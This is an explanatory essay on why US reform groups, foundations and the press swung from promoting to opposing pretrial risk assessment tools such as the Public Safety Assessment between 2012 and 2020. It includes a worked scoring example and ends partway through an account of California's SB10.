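# Why Elite Opinion Reversed on Pretrial Risk Assessment and Similar Algorithmic Tools

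## Bail, risk scores and what counts as a reversal

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a statistical formula that scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Courts in the United States use these scores to help decide whom to release before trial and on what terms. Between about 2012 and 2017, American newspapers, foundations, politicians and justice reformers promoted the tools as a fairer replacement for cash bail, the money a defendant must pay or pledge to go free before trial. By 2020, many of the same organisations opposed them, and California's voters had rejected a law that would have required them.

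### From arrest to trial

More than 10 million people a year are booked into jail in the United States and then see a judge, usually within 24 to 36 hours, according to Lovins and Magnuson (2026) in *Evidence to Move Forward*, their study of pretrial scoring in Multnomah County, Oregon. The judge tells the person the charges, which are still unproven, and decides where they will wait for trial. The mildest option is release on recognizance, which requires only a promise to return to court. The judge can also add conditions, such as regular check-ins or an electronic monitor, or set cash bail. In some cases, the judge can order preventive detention, holding the person because no release condition is sufficient.

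Pretrial procedure varies a good deal. In New Jersey, a defendant charged on a warrant may spend up to 48 hours in the county jail while court staff prepare a recommendation (New Jersey Attorney General, 2016). In the four Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges made the first decision on paper, with no defendant or lawyer present. They had the charges, an officer's sworn statement of a paragraph or two about the arrest, and whatever criminal history they chose to look up.

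Cash bail works as a deposit. The judge sets an amount, often from a bail schedule, which lists amounts by offence. A defendant who pays in full gets the money back at the end of the case if he has attended his hearings. Many people cannot raise the full amount and turn to a bail bond company, which pledges it to the court for a fee, commonly about a tenth of the bail. On bail of $10,000, the family pays $1,000 and does not get it back, even if the prosecutor drops the case a week later. If the defendant disappears, the court can demand the $10,000 from the company, which can then seek the money from the defendant and any relative who co-signed. The company's income depends on judges continuing to set money bail.

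Anyone who can afford neither the deposit nor the fee stays in jail. In *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a 2018 article for defence lawyers in The Champion, Brandon Buskey and Andrea Woods reported that people awaiting trial made up 76 percent of those held by local jails, and that 90 percent of felony defendants could go free if they could afford bail. Someone can lose a job, a home or custody of a child after two days in jail. Detention also raises the chance of a conviction and of a harsher sentence. The public pays for detention too. San Francisco spent over $3.2 million in 2014 and 2015 on jailing people whom prosecutors never charged or whose cases collapsed, according to a court technology committee figure that Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee cited in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020).

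Requiring defendants to pay bail has no obvious benefit. In nearly all states, a defendant forfeits bail only for missing court, not for committing a new crime, so a higher sum gives no added reason to avoid committing one. On court appearance, the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites two studies in which people who owed money only if they failed to appear came back as often as people who had paid in advance. The group is a national initiative that helps courts adopt a risk tool, so it is not neutral in this argument, but the point about forfeiture is a matter of law.

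Reformers proposed sorting people by risk instead of wealth. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *More than 20 cities and states adopt risk assessment tool* (2015) argued that courts were jailing many people who posed little risk while releasing dangerous ones, and that better information could fix both mistakes. But unaffordable bail had let courts detain people without openly ordering it, so a system without money bail needs an explicit way to detain them. *Pretrial Preventive Detention* (2020), a white paper, links the move away from money bail to the growing use of preventive detention, which at least 22 states and the District of Columbia had authorised by 2019. The Supreme Court has accepted the practice while calling detention before trial a "carefully limited exception". Reformers who wanted fewer people in jail had reason to question whether it would stay limited.

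### How past cases become a score

The foundation's own tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), became one of the most widely used. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built it under contract and finished in 2013. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), they began with about 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 jurisdictions, from 2001 to 2011. They discarded about half because data were missing or because the defendant had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss court or pick up a new charge.

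For the remaining 750,000 or so, the developers could see what happened after release. They examined hundreds of characteristics, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health, and kept the nine that best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. Answers from interviews didn't improve the predictions, so the PSA needs only age, the current charge and criminal records. The developers weighted the nine factors using logistic regression, a standard method for relating several characteristics to a yes-or-no outcome. It produces an odds ratio for each factor, which shows how much the odds of the outcome rise when that factor is present. The developers rounded these ratios to whole-number points.

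In the original data, 10 percent of people with the lowest new-arrest score were arrested again before trial, compared with 55 percent of those with the highest. These rates describe groups, so a judge cannot use the score to tell which of two people in the same group will be arrested. A new arrest is also not the same as a new crime, since arrests depend partly on where police are looking. Buskey and Woods thought the tools were perhaps more accurately described as forecasts of police behaviour.

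The rates also vary from place to place, so users need validation, a check of the predictions against what happened to people locally. In the development data, 40 percent of people with the highest missed-court score, a 6, missed court. Lovins and Magnuson found 43 percent in Multnomah County, and Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, found about 52 percent in two New Mexico districts. Higher scores went with more missed hearings in all three datasets, but the likelihood of missing court at a score of 6 differed noticeably.

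### One defendant, scored

Suppose a 22-year-old man is arrested for theft. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has never served a jail or prison sentence. The table gives the point rules from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), with his answers in the last column.

| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest | Defendant |
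|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – | 22 |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger | No |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction | Yes |
| Prior felony conviction | Counted in the row above | 1 | Counted in the row above | No |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | No |
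| Missed court date in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – | One |
| Missed court date, older | 1 | – | – | No |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – | No |
| **His total** | **4** | **7** | **2** | |

A second set of rules converts the totals into the PSA's three outputs. His four points for missed court become a 4 and his seven points for new arrest become a 5, each on a scale of 1 to 6. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag that appears at four points, and he has too few to be flagged. In the development data, 31 percent of people with his missed-court score failed to appear. Of people with his new-arrest score, 48 percent were arrested again, so slightly more than half were not, even with a score of 5 out of 6.

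If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have received two fewer points and scored 4 for new arrest. The PSA also takes almost no account of how serious the current charge is. A 30-year-old with no record who is accused of murder gets the lowest score on both scales and no violence flag.

### The tool, the local rules and the law

Judges get recommendations from these scores through a local table, written by officials in each place, that matches scores to recommendations. Older versions are called the Decision Making Framework and newer ones the Release Conditions Matrix. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) would recommend releasing the 22-year-old, with one phone call and one meeting with court staff every other week. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes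 rules in Dane County, Wisconsin, under which a 5 on either scale was enough for a recommendation of cash bail, so he would have received one there. The county has since changed its matrix, but for a time the same record and PSA scores would have led to opposite recommendations in the two places, and Dane County's would have been cash bail, which the tool was supposed to replace.

Judges in Multnomah County decide on release without the scores and use them only to set how closely staff will monitor the people they release. The county leaves the violence flag out of the report because it doubts the flag's accuracy.

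Judges everywhere can depart from the recommendation, and they often do. Imai and colleagues' Utah experiment randomized whether the judge saw the PSA report for each defendant. Judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1 percent of all cases with the report and 52.7 percent without it. Release was both recommended and granted in only 18 percent of cases with a report, so roughly seven in ten people recommended for release faced cash bail. Judges released someone against the recommendation in about 5 percent of cases. Judging the algorithm by who is in jail therefore means judging at least the formula, the local policy and the judges' decisions together.

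The PSA's sponsors control its formula but not the local policy for using it. In *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research forbids users to alter the factors or the points, or even to add them up by hand. The matrix is set locally, so the organisation can only advise on it, and its advice has changed. In the same document, it tells courts to drop recommendations of detention, recommendations of money bail and automatic increases for serious charges, all of which early adopters had used, and to stop colouring the high-score boxes orange and red. The sponsors continued to recommend the tool throughout. New Jersey's 2024 framework still has the detention recommendations, the automatic increases and the red boxes.

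The law governing a risk tool can also change without changing the tool or ending its use. In 2022 New Jersey's legislature required court staff to recommend "no release" for certain gun charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) rewrote their framework to match, but the PSA's points stayed the same. California's 2018 law, Senate Bill 10, abolished cash bail and required counties to use a validated tool, but Faddoul and colleagues note that 42 of the 46 counties with pretrial services already used one in 2015. Striking down the requirement would not by itself remove the tool from any courtroom. A person can therefore consistently favour the PSA and oppose Senate Bill 10, or dislike the PSA but accept it in exchange for ending cash bail.

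### Four ways to get an apparent reversal

Elite opinion here means the positions that media, advocacy groups, foundations, experts and officeholders take publicly, in editorials, policy statements, testimony, grants and legislative votes. A referendum result is evidence of what voters think, and elite opinion may or may not have influenced them.

When the balance of such positions swings from praise to hostility, some organisations may have changed their minds, but the swing alone doesn't show this. Showing that an organisation reversed requires two dated statements from it about the same thing. Endorsing the PSA in 2014 and attacking Senate Bill 10 in 2020 would not be enough, because the first is a risk assessment tool and the second is a bail law. An organisation that had no position in 2014 and opposed the tools in 2020 has not reversed either, since it had no earlier view to abandon.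 The best evidence is a statement in which the organisation acknowledges its earlier view and explains why it changed, though its public reasons may not be the ones that mattered internally.

A group may appear to reverse its position because the proposal changed, even though its beliefs did not. For example, it might support a score that helps judges release more people, then oppose a statute that makes the score compulsory and expands preventive detention. A researcher can check this by comparing the earlier and later proposals and seeing whether the group objects to the new clauses. If it would still support a version without them, it has not turned against the tool.

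An organisation's leadership or allies can also change while its name stays the same. A new director arrives, a funder leaves, or a coalition partner makes opposition to the tools a condition of working together. Staff lists, grant records and joint letters would show these changes, and a shift in the organisation's position soon afterwards would suggest that they caused it. If the former director still defends the tools in her next job, the position probably changed because she was replaced, not because new evidence persuaded her.

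Finally, different organisations may become prominent. Suppose reporters in 2014 quoted ten groups on bail reform, eight of them favourable to risk scores, and in 2020 quoted ten other groups, eight of them hostile. The opinion reported in newspapers would have reversed even if no group had changed its view. To detect this, a researcher has to choose the list of organisations at the start and track all of them, including those that reporters stopped quoting. The researcher also has to count separately which organisations testified, signed statements and were quoted each year.

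## How media and advocacy positions changed, 2012 to 2020

### Early enthusiasm and a first warning

Kentucky's courts began using the PSA in 2013, and publicity over the next few years was mostly favorable. On 26 June 2015 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation announced that 21 more jurisdictions would adopt the tool, bringing the total to 29, including all of Arizona, Kentucky and New Jersey. The foundation estimated that only about a tenth of American courts then used any risk assessment before trial. It said the PSA had been proven to be "both race- and gender-neutral" and pointed to Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the jail population had dropped by nearly 20 percent. But the foundation measured that drop from when the county began preparing to use the tool, so part of it may have come before judges saw any scores.

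The New York Times reported the announcement under the headline "Turning the Granting of Bail Into a Science", which CDIA, the consumer data industry's trade association, repeated on its website. A law blog post, *Bail Decisions Based on Algorithms* (2015), quotes several paragraphs of the story. The reporter presented the formula as a modern aid to judges in a difficult task. The sceptics mentioned in the story objected that the formula left out things judges normally ask about, such as a defendant's job, community ties and drug use. Two weeks later, in a story excerpted in *Should science have a role in bail decisions?* (2015), Daniel Dale of the Toronto Star asked whether a computer program could take the bias out of bail, treating the program as a possible cure for bias rather than a suspected cause.

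Politicians also supported risk tools. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited Kentucky's use of one as a model when he promoted his No Money Bail Act of 2016. He added that reformers would have to be vigilant about building tools without racial bias.

New Jersey became the reformers' main example. Its bail law, adopted in 2014, took effect in 2017. The Drug Policy Alliance, which says it led the campaign, described the law in a release that appears in ENEWSPF's *Bill Provides Grants to States to Replace Money Bail System* (2017). Release without payment became the default for most defendants, courts had to use a validated risk tool, and judges could detain people they considered truly dangerous. The Alliance credited the reform with cutting the jail population by a third. The law it took credit for combined a mandatory risk score with preventive detention, much as California's Senate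 Bill 10 would in 2018.

The first prominent warning was about sentencing, not bail. In August 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder told the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers he worried that judges in some states would base sentences partly on a defendant's education, income or neighbourhood, and so worsen existing disparities (*Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense*, 2014). The PSA uses none of those factors. Holder also praised risk assessment for helping parole boards choose candidates for early release, and he asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study its use in sentencing.

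NACDL publicised Holder's warning in *U.S. Attorney General Eric H. Holder, Jr. Addresses Nation's Criminal Defense Bar* (2014). Jessica Eaglin (2014) wrote that Holder was "right to be concerned" in *Breaking Down the Risk-Based Sentencing Divide* for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. So people in the reform movement were voicing unease about scoring defendants before the PSA's big expansion, though they were discussing sentencing rather than pretrial release.

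### ProPublica's story

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that officials in Broward County, Florida, relied on. The reporters concluded that the software overestimated the risk that Black defendants would reoffend. They also quoted Holder's warning, bringing it to a new audience.

Other outlets soon covered ProPublica's story. NPR had done so by 24 May and the Washington Post followed in August, according to a list in *The Biased Algorithm* (2019). That law journal article credits ProPublica with having "kickstarted a public debate". A year after the story, MIT Technology Review's *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (2017) opened by recalling its headline and teaser, and called it striking. Simonite (2020) wrote in Wired's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* that concern about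 biased data in risk scores "broke into the mainstream" with the investigation.

The story made racial bias in risk scores a subject for general readers. Reform groups did not turn against pretrial tools immediately. COMPAS was a different product from the PSA, and even the Post's follow-up was headlined "The Machines that Could Rid Courtrooms of Racism". The two biggest endorsements of pretrial tools came the following year.

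### 2017, the high point

On 10 May 2017, five organisations of defence lawyers endorsed the tools: NACDL, the American Council of Chief Defenders, Gideon's Promise, the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD) and the National Legal Aid and Defenders Association. In NAPD's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, they "strongly endorse and call for" validated tools in all jurisdictions as a necessary part of fair pretrial release.

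The defenders answered that the objection about race should shape how courts introduce and monitor the tools but should not deter anyone from using them. For evidence they cited the Arnold Foundation's report from Kentucky, where Black and white defendants in the same risk category missed court and were rearrested at almost identical rates. They also cited New Jersey, which was releasing 90 percent of defendants a few months into its reform, but they admitted that nobody yet knew the effect on Black and Hispanic defendants. They attached conditions to their support, including that defence lawyers should help choose the tool and that prosecutors who wanted someone detained should have to prove the need for it at a separate hearing.

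Ten weeks later, on 20 July, Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act. According to their press release (Vote Smart, 2017), states could compete for $10 million over three years if they moved away from money bail, and another $5 million would pay for national data on pretrial cases. The first principle for winning a grant was to replace money bail with individual risk assessments. States would have to check the tools regularly against local outcomes, and the tools could not produce unwarranted disparities by race or any other protected category. The bill also called for a presumption of release and early access to a lawyer.

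In a New York Times op-ed the same day, the senators praised Kentucky and New Jersey for moving to assessments of "factors such as criminal history and substance abuse". Both states used the PSA, which does not include drug use as a factor. The senators also wrote that such factors were better indicators of who "ought to be held without bail", so they clearly expected risk scores to influence detention.

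The senators claimed the support of more than 40 organisations and named eight: the Pretrial Justice Institute, the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the NAACP, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), NACDL and the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys. Two of the eight issued their own statements. NACDL praised the bill in *Nation's Criminal Defense Bar Applauds Introduction of Bipartisan Pretrial Integrity and Safety* (2017) and noted its steps to keep risk tools from producing disparities. The ACLU (2017) called the bill "a strong step" but said it wasn't perfect, and promised to keep working against all preventive detention. Its statement did not mention risk tools.

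A reporter for KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, still described the data-driven evaluations as "thought to reduce" racial and economic disparities in *Kamala Harris and Rand Paul Introduce National Bail Reform Bill* (2017). The R Street Institute, a think tank on the free-market right, also strongly supported the bill the next spring in *Support The Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act* (2018). The bill never left the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB1593* (2017), so its supporters never had to defend a real grant programme.

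Some reformers already opposed the tools. Three days before Harris and Paul introduced their bill, Human Rights Watch (2017) wrote to two reform groups, the Katal Center and Civil Rights Corps, about a list of eight principles for bail reform. Human Rights Watch agreed with all but one, which accepted risk tools with safeguards. John Raphling, the senior researcher who signed the letter, said reformers should "oppose use of these tools entirely". He said officials could later rescale the scores to detain more people, and that New Jersey was already making adjustments under political pressure.

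By autumn the argument had reached the specialist press and legislatures. In October the Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, collected short opinions for *Debating Risk-Assessment Tools*. Elizabeth Glazer, who ran New York City's criminal justice office, called the tools a major factor in the city's low incarceration rate. Jon Wool of the Vera Institute of Justice accepted that they could entrench racial disparities but thought money bail was worse. Hannah Sassaman of the Media Mobilizing Project, a Philadelphia activist group, objected that most of them really forecast policing, as Buskey and Woods would the next year, but she asked for communities to test the tools and correct for their bias, not for abolition. On 9 November a group of academics sent *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (2017) about a bill the state Senate had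 just passed, and reproduced the clause that would require the tools before trial.

### The 2018 statement and the foundation's reply

At the end of July 2018, more than 100 civil rights, technology and community groups issued a joint statement against adopting risk tools as the replacement for money bail. The Leadership Conference's press release, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, lists the ACLU and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund among them. Both groups and the Leadership Conference had been on the senators' list a year earlier. "We can't simply end money bail and replace it with risk assessments," said Vanita Gupta, the Leadership Conference's president.

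The groups urged places that didn't have the tools to end money bail without adopting them, arguing that the scores could worsen racial disparities and justify more jailing. They asked places that kept the tools to open them to independent testing and legal challenge, and to remove unwarranted racial disparities. This second request is close to what the defenders had asked for in May 2017 and to the safeguards in the Harris–Paul bill, so the disagreement was over whether a place should adopt a tool at all.

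Coalition members disagreed about the tools. Mark Houldin of Philadelphia's public defender office read the statement as allowing carefully limited uses that would reduce jailing. Rachel Foran of the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund told Route Fifty (2018), a news site for state and local officials, that courts should use the tools only where they demonstrably shrink the jail population. The Center for Media Justice wanted jurisdictions to find an alternative. Sassaman, who had taken part in the 2017 debate, now said that reformers could end money bail without the tools, but she demanded community power over any that courts adopted.

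The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied on 31 July, reaffirming the value of risk assessments and saying that the groups had misunderstood the tools' role, since judges may use or ignore the information. It agreed that tools should be transparent, that independent researchers should check them regularly, and that fundamental reform takes more than a score. The foundation's position had not changed, but it was claiming less than in 2015, when it had presented the PSA as proven to be race-neutral. It now wrote that data-informed approaches "can help" to address racial disparities. It was also launching a national project to spread the PSA further.

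### Defenders and academics in 2019

The five defender organisations revised their endorsement in March 2019. ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA's *Joint Statement* (2019) supports a validated tool only where local defence lawyers and affected communities have given reason to think it will reduce detention and racial bias. The groups dropped the phrase "in all jurisdictions", the success stories from New Jersey, Kentucky and elsewhere, and the line about not letting concerns over race deter anyone. They added that courts should use the scores only to find the least restrictive conditions of release, never to justify detention.

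The national groups explained in a footnote that their first statement had come from concern about wealth-based detention and from the tools' successes in some places. Since then, they wrote, people had raised "many thoughtful concerns" about racial disparities, and some local defenders believed they could win fairer systems without the tools. The national groups now left the choice to local defenders. They had publicly acknowledged changing their position, but they did not oppose the tools, so a county whose defenders wanted the PSA could still quote them in support of it.

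In July, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton went much further in an open statement. "These problems cannot be resolved with technical fixes," they wrote, and they recommended other reforms. They sent the statement to officials in California, Los Angeles and Missouri. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), a page from Harvard's internet research centre, the Berkman Klein Center, summarises the statement, which the centre's directors Martha Minow and Jonathan Zittrain both signed. A copy with the same title (2019), addressed to an Illinois Supreme Court commission, is dated 30 June and states that the signatories were writing in a personal capacity.

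Other researchers disagreed publicly almost at once. When a related op-ed appeared in the New York Times, a group of them replied in Law360 with *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. They said they respected many of the signatories, but that the statement was inaccurate about both the strengths and the weaknesses of the tools. The Center for Court Innovation, a nonprofit that works with New York's courts, took a middle position in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2019 report produced with Arnold funding. Its researchers called the racial concerns real, but also found that courts without a tool often fell short in reducing unnecessary detention. The letter from the 27 shows that prominent academics opposed the tools in 2019, but not that academics as a group had turned against them.

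### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

The clearest reversal came on 7 February 2020, when the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for risk tools. The Baltimore nonprofit had promoted them for years, and New Jersey had adopted them partly at its urging. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) states that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution", whatever their science, brand or age, because they draw on data that reflect structural racism.

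The staff admitted they had been wrong. They had expected that tools showing how rarely released people miss court or are rearrested would persuade judges to release more people without bail. Pretrial release rose considerably in some places but not in many others, and racial disparities persisted in both. About three years earlier, the staff had "heard but did not fully appreciate" objections from civil rights groups, researchers and people who had been through the system. They wrote that they had been too intent on fighting money bail to listen and "did not have the right people at the table", particularly people with direct experience of jail.

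By this account, the institute heard the objections around 2017, when it was supporting the Harris–Paul bill, and took three years to accept them. Tenille Patterson, an executive partner there, told Simonite that since 2018 the group had emphasised racial justice more and had listened more to grassroots organisations, whose members called the scores "tools of harm". She cited New Jersey as a state where the tools had not worked out. The jail population there had fallen by nearly half but remained about 50 percent Black and 30 percent white. A spokesman for the state's courts replied that nobody could expect the PSA alone to undo centuries of inequity, and that the reforms had kept many Black and Hispanic defendants out of jail.

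The institute's staff wrote that they had always opposed using the tools to make detention decisions, and were now extending that opposition to conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring. Their claim of long-standing opposition is in some tension with New Jersey's framework, which can recommend detention, though the courts, not the institute, wrote it.

In February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute's staff based their opposition on racism in the data. In November they published a longer paper, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), which also argued that the tools cannot reliably predict what released people will do. James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan led a group of criminologists and law professors who challenged that paper, the University of Virginia reported. The three were still defending the tools the next year, though Desmarais et al.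 (2021) described them as "once widely regarded as a promising strategy".

### Who moved and who did not

| Organisation | Earlier position | Later position | Dates | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial Justice Institute | Promoted the tools as part of replacing cash bail | Opposed them, even for setting release conditions | By 2014; February 2020 | Changed its mind, by its own account; new allies may have contributed |
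| ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA | Endorsed validated tools in all jurisdictions | Supported them where local defenders and communities agree | May 2017; March 2019 | Changed their minds in part |
| The Leadership Conference | Supported the Harris–Paul bill | Urged courts to end money bail without the tools | July 2017; July 2018 | Different proposals; a change of mind is possible |
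| NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund | Supported the Harris–Paul bill | Joined the 2018 statement | July 2017; July 2018 | Same |
| ACLU | Supported the bill as imperfect, without mentioning tools | Joined the 2018 statement | July 2017; July 2018 | Same |
| Media Mobilizing Project | Critical; wanted communities to test and correct tools | Preferred reform without tools; wanted power over any that remained | October 2017; July 2018 | Hardened, from a critical start |
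| Brooklyn Community Bail Fund and Center for Media Justice | No known endorsement | Joined the 2018 statement | July 2018 | Newly prominent |
| 27 academics | No known joint position | Recommended other reforms | July 2019 | Newly prominent |
| Human Rights Watch | Opposed any use | Opposed any use | July 2017; February 2020 | None |
| Laura and John Arnold Foundation | Promoted the PSA | Reaffirmed the tools, with more modest claims | June 2015; July 2018 | None |
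| Conference of Chief Justices | Supported the tools | Still supported them | By 2020; August 2020 | None |

Only the institute clearly went from promoting the tools to opposing them. The defenders went part of the way.

The three civil rights groups are the hardest to classify. The evidence that they supported the Harris–Paul bill is mostly the senators' own list of supporters, and a group could have backed the bill purely to end money bail. The official summary, the Congressional Research Service's *Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act of 2017* (2017), covers a data programme and grants to replace money bail but does not mention risk tools. But the senators put risk assessment first among their conditions. Groups that let the senators name them alongside those conditions in 2017 were at least willing to tolerate the tools, and a year later they were campaigning against adopting them. Perhaps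 they had never liked the tools and had become less willing to accept them in order to end money bail.

Public statements seldom mention changes of leadership or allies, so such changes are hard to detect. Patterson's remarks about grassroots organisations are the best hint of one. Money doesn't explain the institute's move in any simple way, because the institute turned against its funder's own product. Simonite reported that it had received more than $500,000 since 2017 from Arnold Ventures, the foundation's new name.

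All these groups left dated statements, which probably makes change look more common than it was, since a group that keeps its view has little reason to announce it. A substantial number of groups kept their positions. Three days after the institute's announcement, Human Rights Watch (2020) told California's court administrators that it had "unequivocally opposed" any use of the tools in its California report and its later writing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the Arnold-funded initiative that distributes the PSA, replied to the institute within about a week that the tool was one strategy among several. In a later article for Law360, it listed the Conference of Chief Justices, the National Institute of Corrections, the American Bar Association and the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) among the supporters of pretrial assessments.

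That list comes from an interested party, but an opponent of the tools confirms part of it. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, Clayton (2020), who directs the bail industry's American Bail Coalition, complained that the chief justices' conference still supported the tools and that chief justices in more than 20 states were pressing for them. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) shows the pretrial agencies still defending them four years later. Broadly, the organisations that run courts and pretrial services kept their position, while several groups that campaign for defendants changed theirs.

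### What the newspapers show

Nobody seems to have measured how favourable or hostile press coverage of pretrial risk tools was from 2012 to 2020. The closest study is Media Cloud's *Bail Reform*, produced for the Ford Foundation, which examined 5,056 stories from over 1,300 outlets between November 2017 and November 2018. It found many explainers about algorithms in court, many of which raised concerns about bias and secrecy. But the study covers only one year, after the argument had started, so it cannot show a change in tone.

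A count of stories could easily mislead. Of 543 stories on California's bail bill, about 80 (15 percent) were copies of two NPR reports. The more widely copied report was about reformers who feared the law would do more harm than good.

Studies covering longer periods are about bail reform in general. Slakoff and Dillavou (2025), in *A 'Simmering Political Issue'*, read 20 years of coverage in high-circulation newspapers. They found that the papers went from treating reform as a needed answer to class and racial bias to treating it as a political fight and a danger to the public. This later concern about danger is nearly the opposite of the civil rights groups' complaint that the tools would keep too many people in jail. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *How the Houston Chronicle's Coverage of Bond Misinforms the Public* analyses 499 articles from 2015 to 2021, but they come from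 one newspaper, and an advocacy group coded them.

The media record is only illustrative, because it is easy to pick headlines that tell a neat story. The New York Times published "Turning the Granting of Bail Into a Science" in 2015 and later "An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away". MediaJustice, an Oakland activist group, publicised the later article because it drew on the group's research. The Marshall Project's *Algorithms* index page lists "In Defense of Risk-Assessment Tools" from October 2017 and "Can Racist Algorithms Be Fixed?" from July 2019. The first was an outside contributor's opinion piece and the second was a news report, so the two are little evidence of the editors' views.

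Critical headlines cluster around the institute's reversal. The Safety and Justice Challenge's reading list, *What we're reading*, includes one from The Appeal, dated the same day, about new data suggesting that the tools had little effect on pretrial jailing. According to the list's summary, around a third of American counties were using the tools by then. Yet favourable pieces kept appearing. Arnold Ventures lists a Washington Post article from about March 2020 by researchers who had found that algorithms help criminal justice officials make better decisions.

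## California's Proposition 25 and its coalitions

On 3 November 2020, Californians voted by a margin of nearly 13 points to reject Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law to abolish cash bail and make risk tools compulsory. Reform groups that had once backed the bill campaigned against it, on the same side as the bail companies it would have put out of business.

### The bill that reformers sponsored

Senator Bob Hertzberg, a Los Angeles Democrat, introduced the bill on 5 December 2016, with Assemblyman Rob Bonta as a principal coauthor. The first text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2016), contained only findings and a statement of intent. Its goals were to have fewer people in jail before trial, reduce racial and economic disparities, and keep anyone from staying in jail just for lack of bail money. It did not yet propose a way to meet these goals, though one finding praised "evidence-based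 practices" that help judges assess how a defendant would do on release.

As of 27 March 2017, the bill would have required each county to set up a pretrial services agency, according to a staff analysis prepared for a hearing the next week (California Senate Committee on Public Safety, 2017). The agency would run a risk assessment on most people booked into jail and recommend conditions of release. A judge who departed from its recommendation would have to give reasons. Counties would have to publish their tool's factors and weights, along with the data used to validate it.

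The bill required risk tools from early on, and the reform groups behind it knew this. The Ella Baker Center for Human Rights, one of the sponsors, told the committee that a "validated risk-assessment tool" would help replace a bail system that punished poverty.

The March 2017 bill let prosecutors ask a judge to hold someone until trial in only three situations, all taken from the state constitution: a capital charge; a violent or sexual felony where releasing the defendant would probably lead to great bodily harm; and a felony where the defendant had threatened someone with great bodily harm and would probably carry out the threat. The judge could not consider the risk assessment at hearings on these requests. The bill kept cash bail as a last resort, in amounts the defendant could pay without substantial hardship.

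Nine organisations sponsored the bill, bringing the idea to the legislature and working to pass it: the ACLU of California, the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, the California Public Defenders Association, Californians for Safety and Justice, the Ella Baker Center, Essie Justice Group, the union SEIU California, Silicon Valley De-Bug and the Western Center on Law & Poverty. Dozens more supported it, including California Attorneys for Criminal Justice, which represents defence lawyers, and the San Jose branch of the NAACP. Bail agents and associations of police, sheriffs' deputies and prosecutors opposed it.

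The state Senate passed the bill 26 to 11 on 31 May 2017. A month later the Judicial Council of California (2017), which makes policy for the state's courts, wrote to the Assembly that it had "a number of significant concerns". Governor Jerry Brown and Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye then said they supported bail reform in principle but wanted more time to negotiate.

### Dating the rewriting

Accounts differ on when the bill became the version reformers opposed. White (2020), in *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?*, dates the change to July 2017. She quotes John Raphling of Human Rights Watch, who said lawmakers had made the bill "something entirely different".

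The version history points to August 2018 instead. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists nine versions, including one from 5 July 2017, but the July changes were modest. According to the Davis Vanguard's *Key Changes Allow Bail Reform Legislation to Pass Assembly Public Safety Committee*, those changes clarified that risk tools would still count criminal history, let judges charge defendants for pretrial services if they could afford it, and gave victims of serious felonies notice before a release. Hertzberg amended the bill twice more that summer. After 6 September 2017, nothing happened to it for eleven months.

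The next version, dated 20 August 2018, was the decisive rewrite. CSAC's *Administration of Justice Bills of Interest* (2018), a bulletin from the state's association of counties, describes that day's amendments as striking the bill's language and enacting a new pretrial system. Hertzberg had made the rewrite public the week before.

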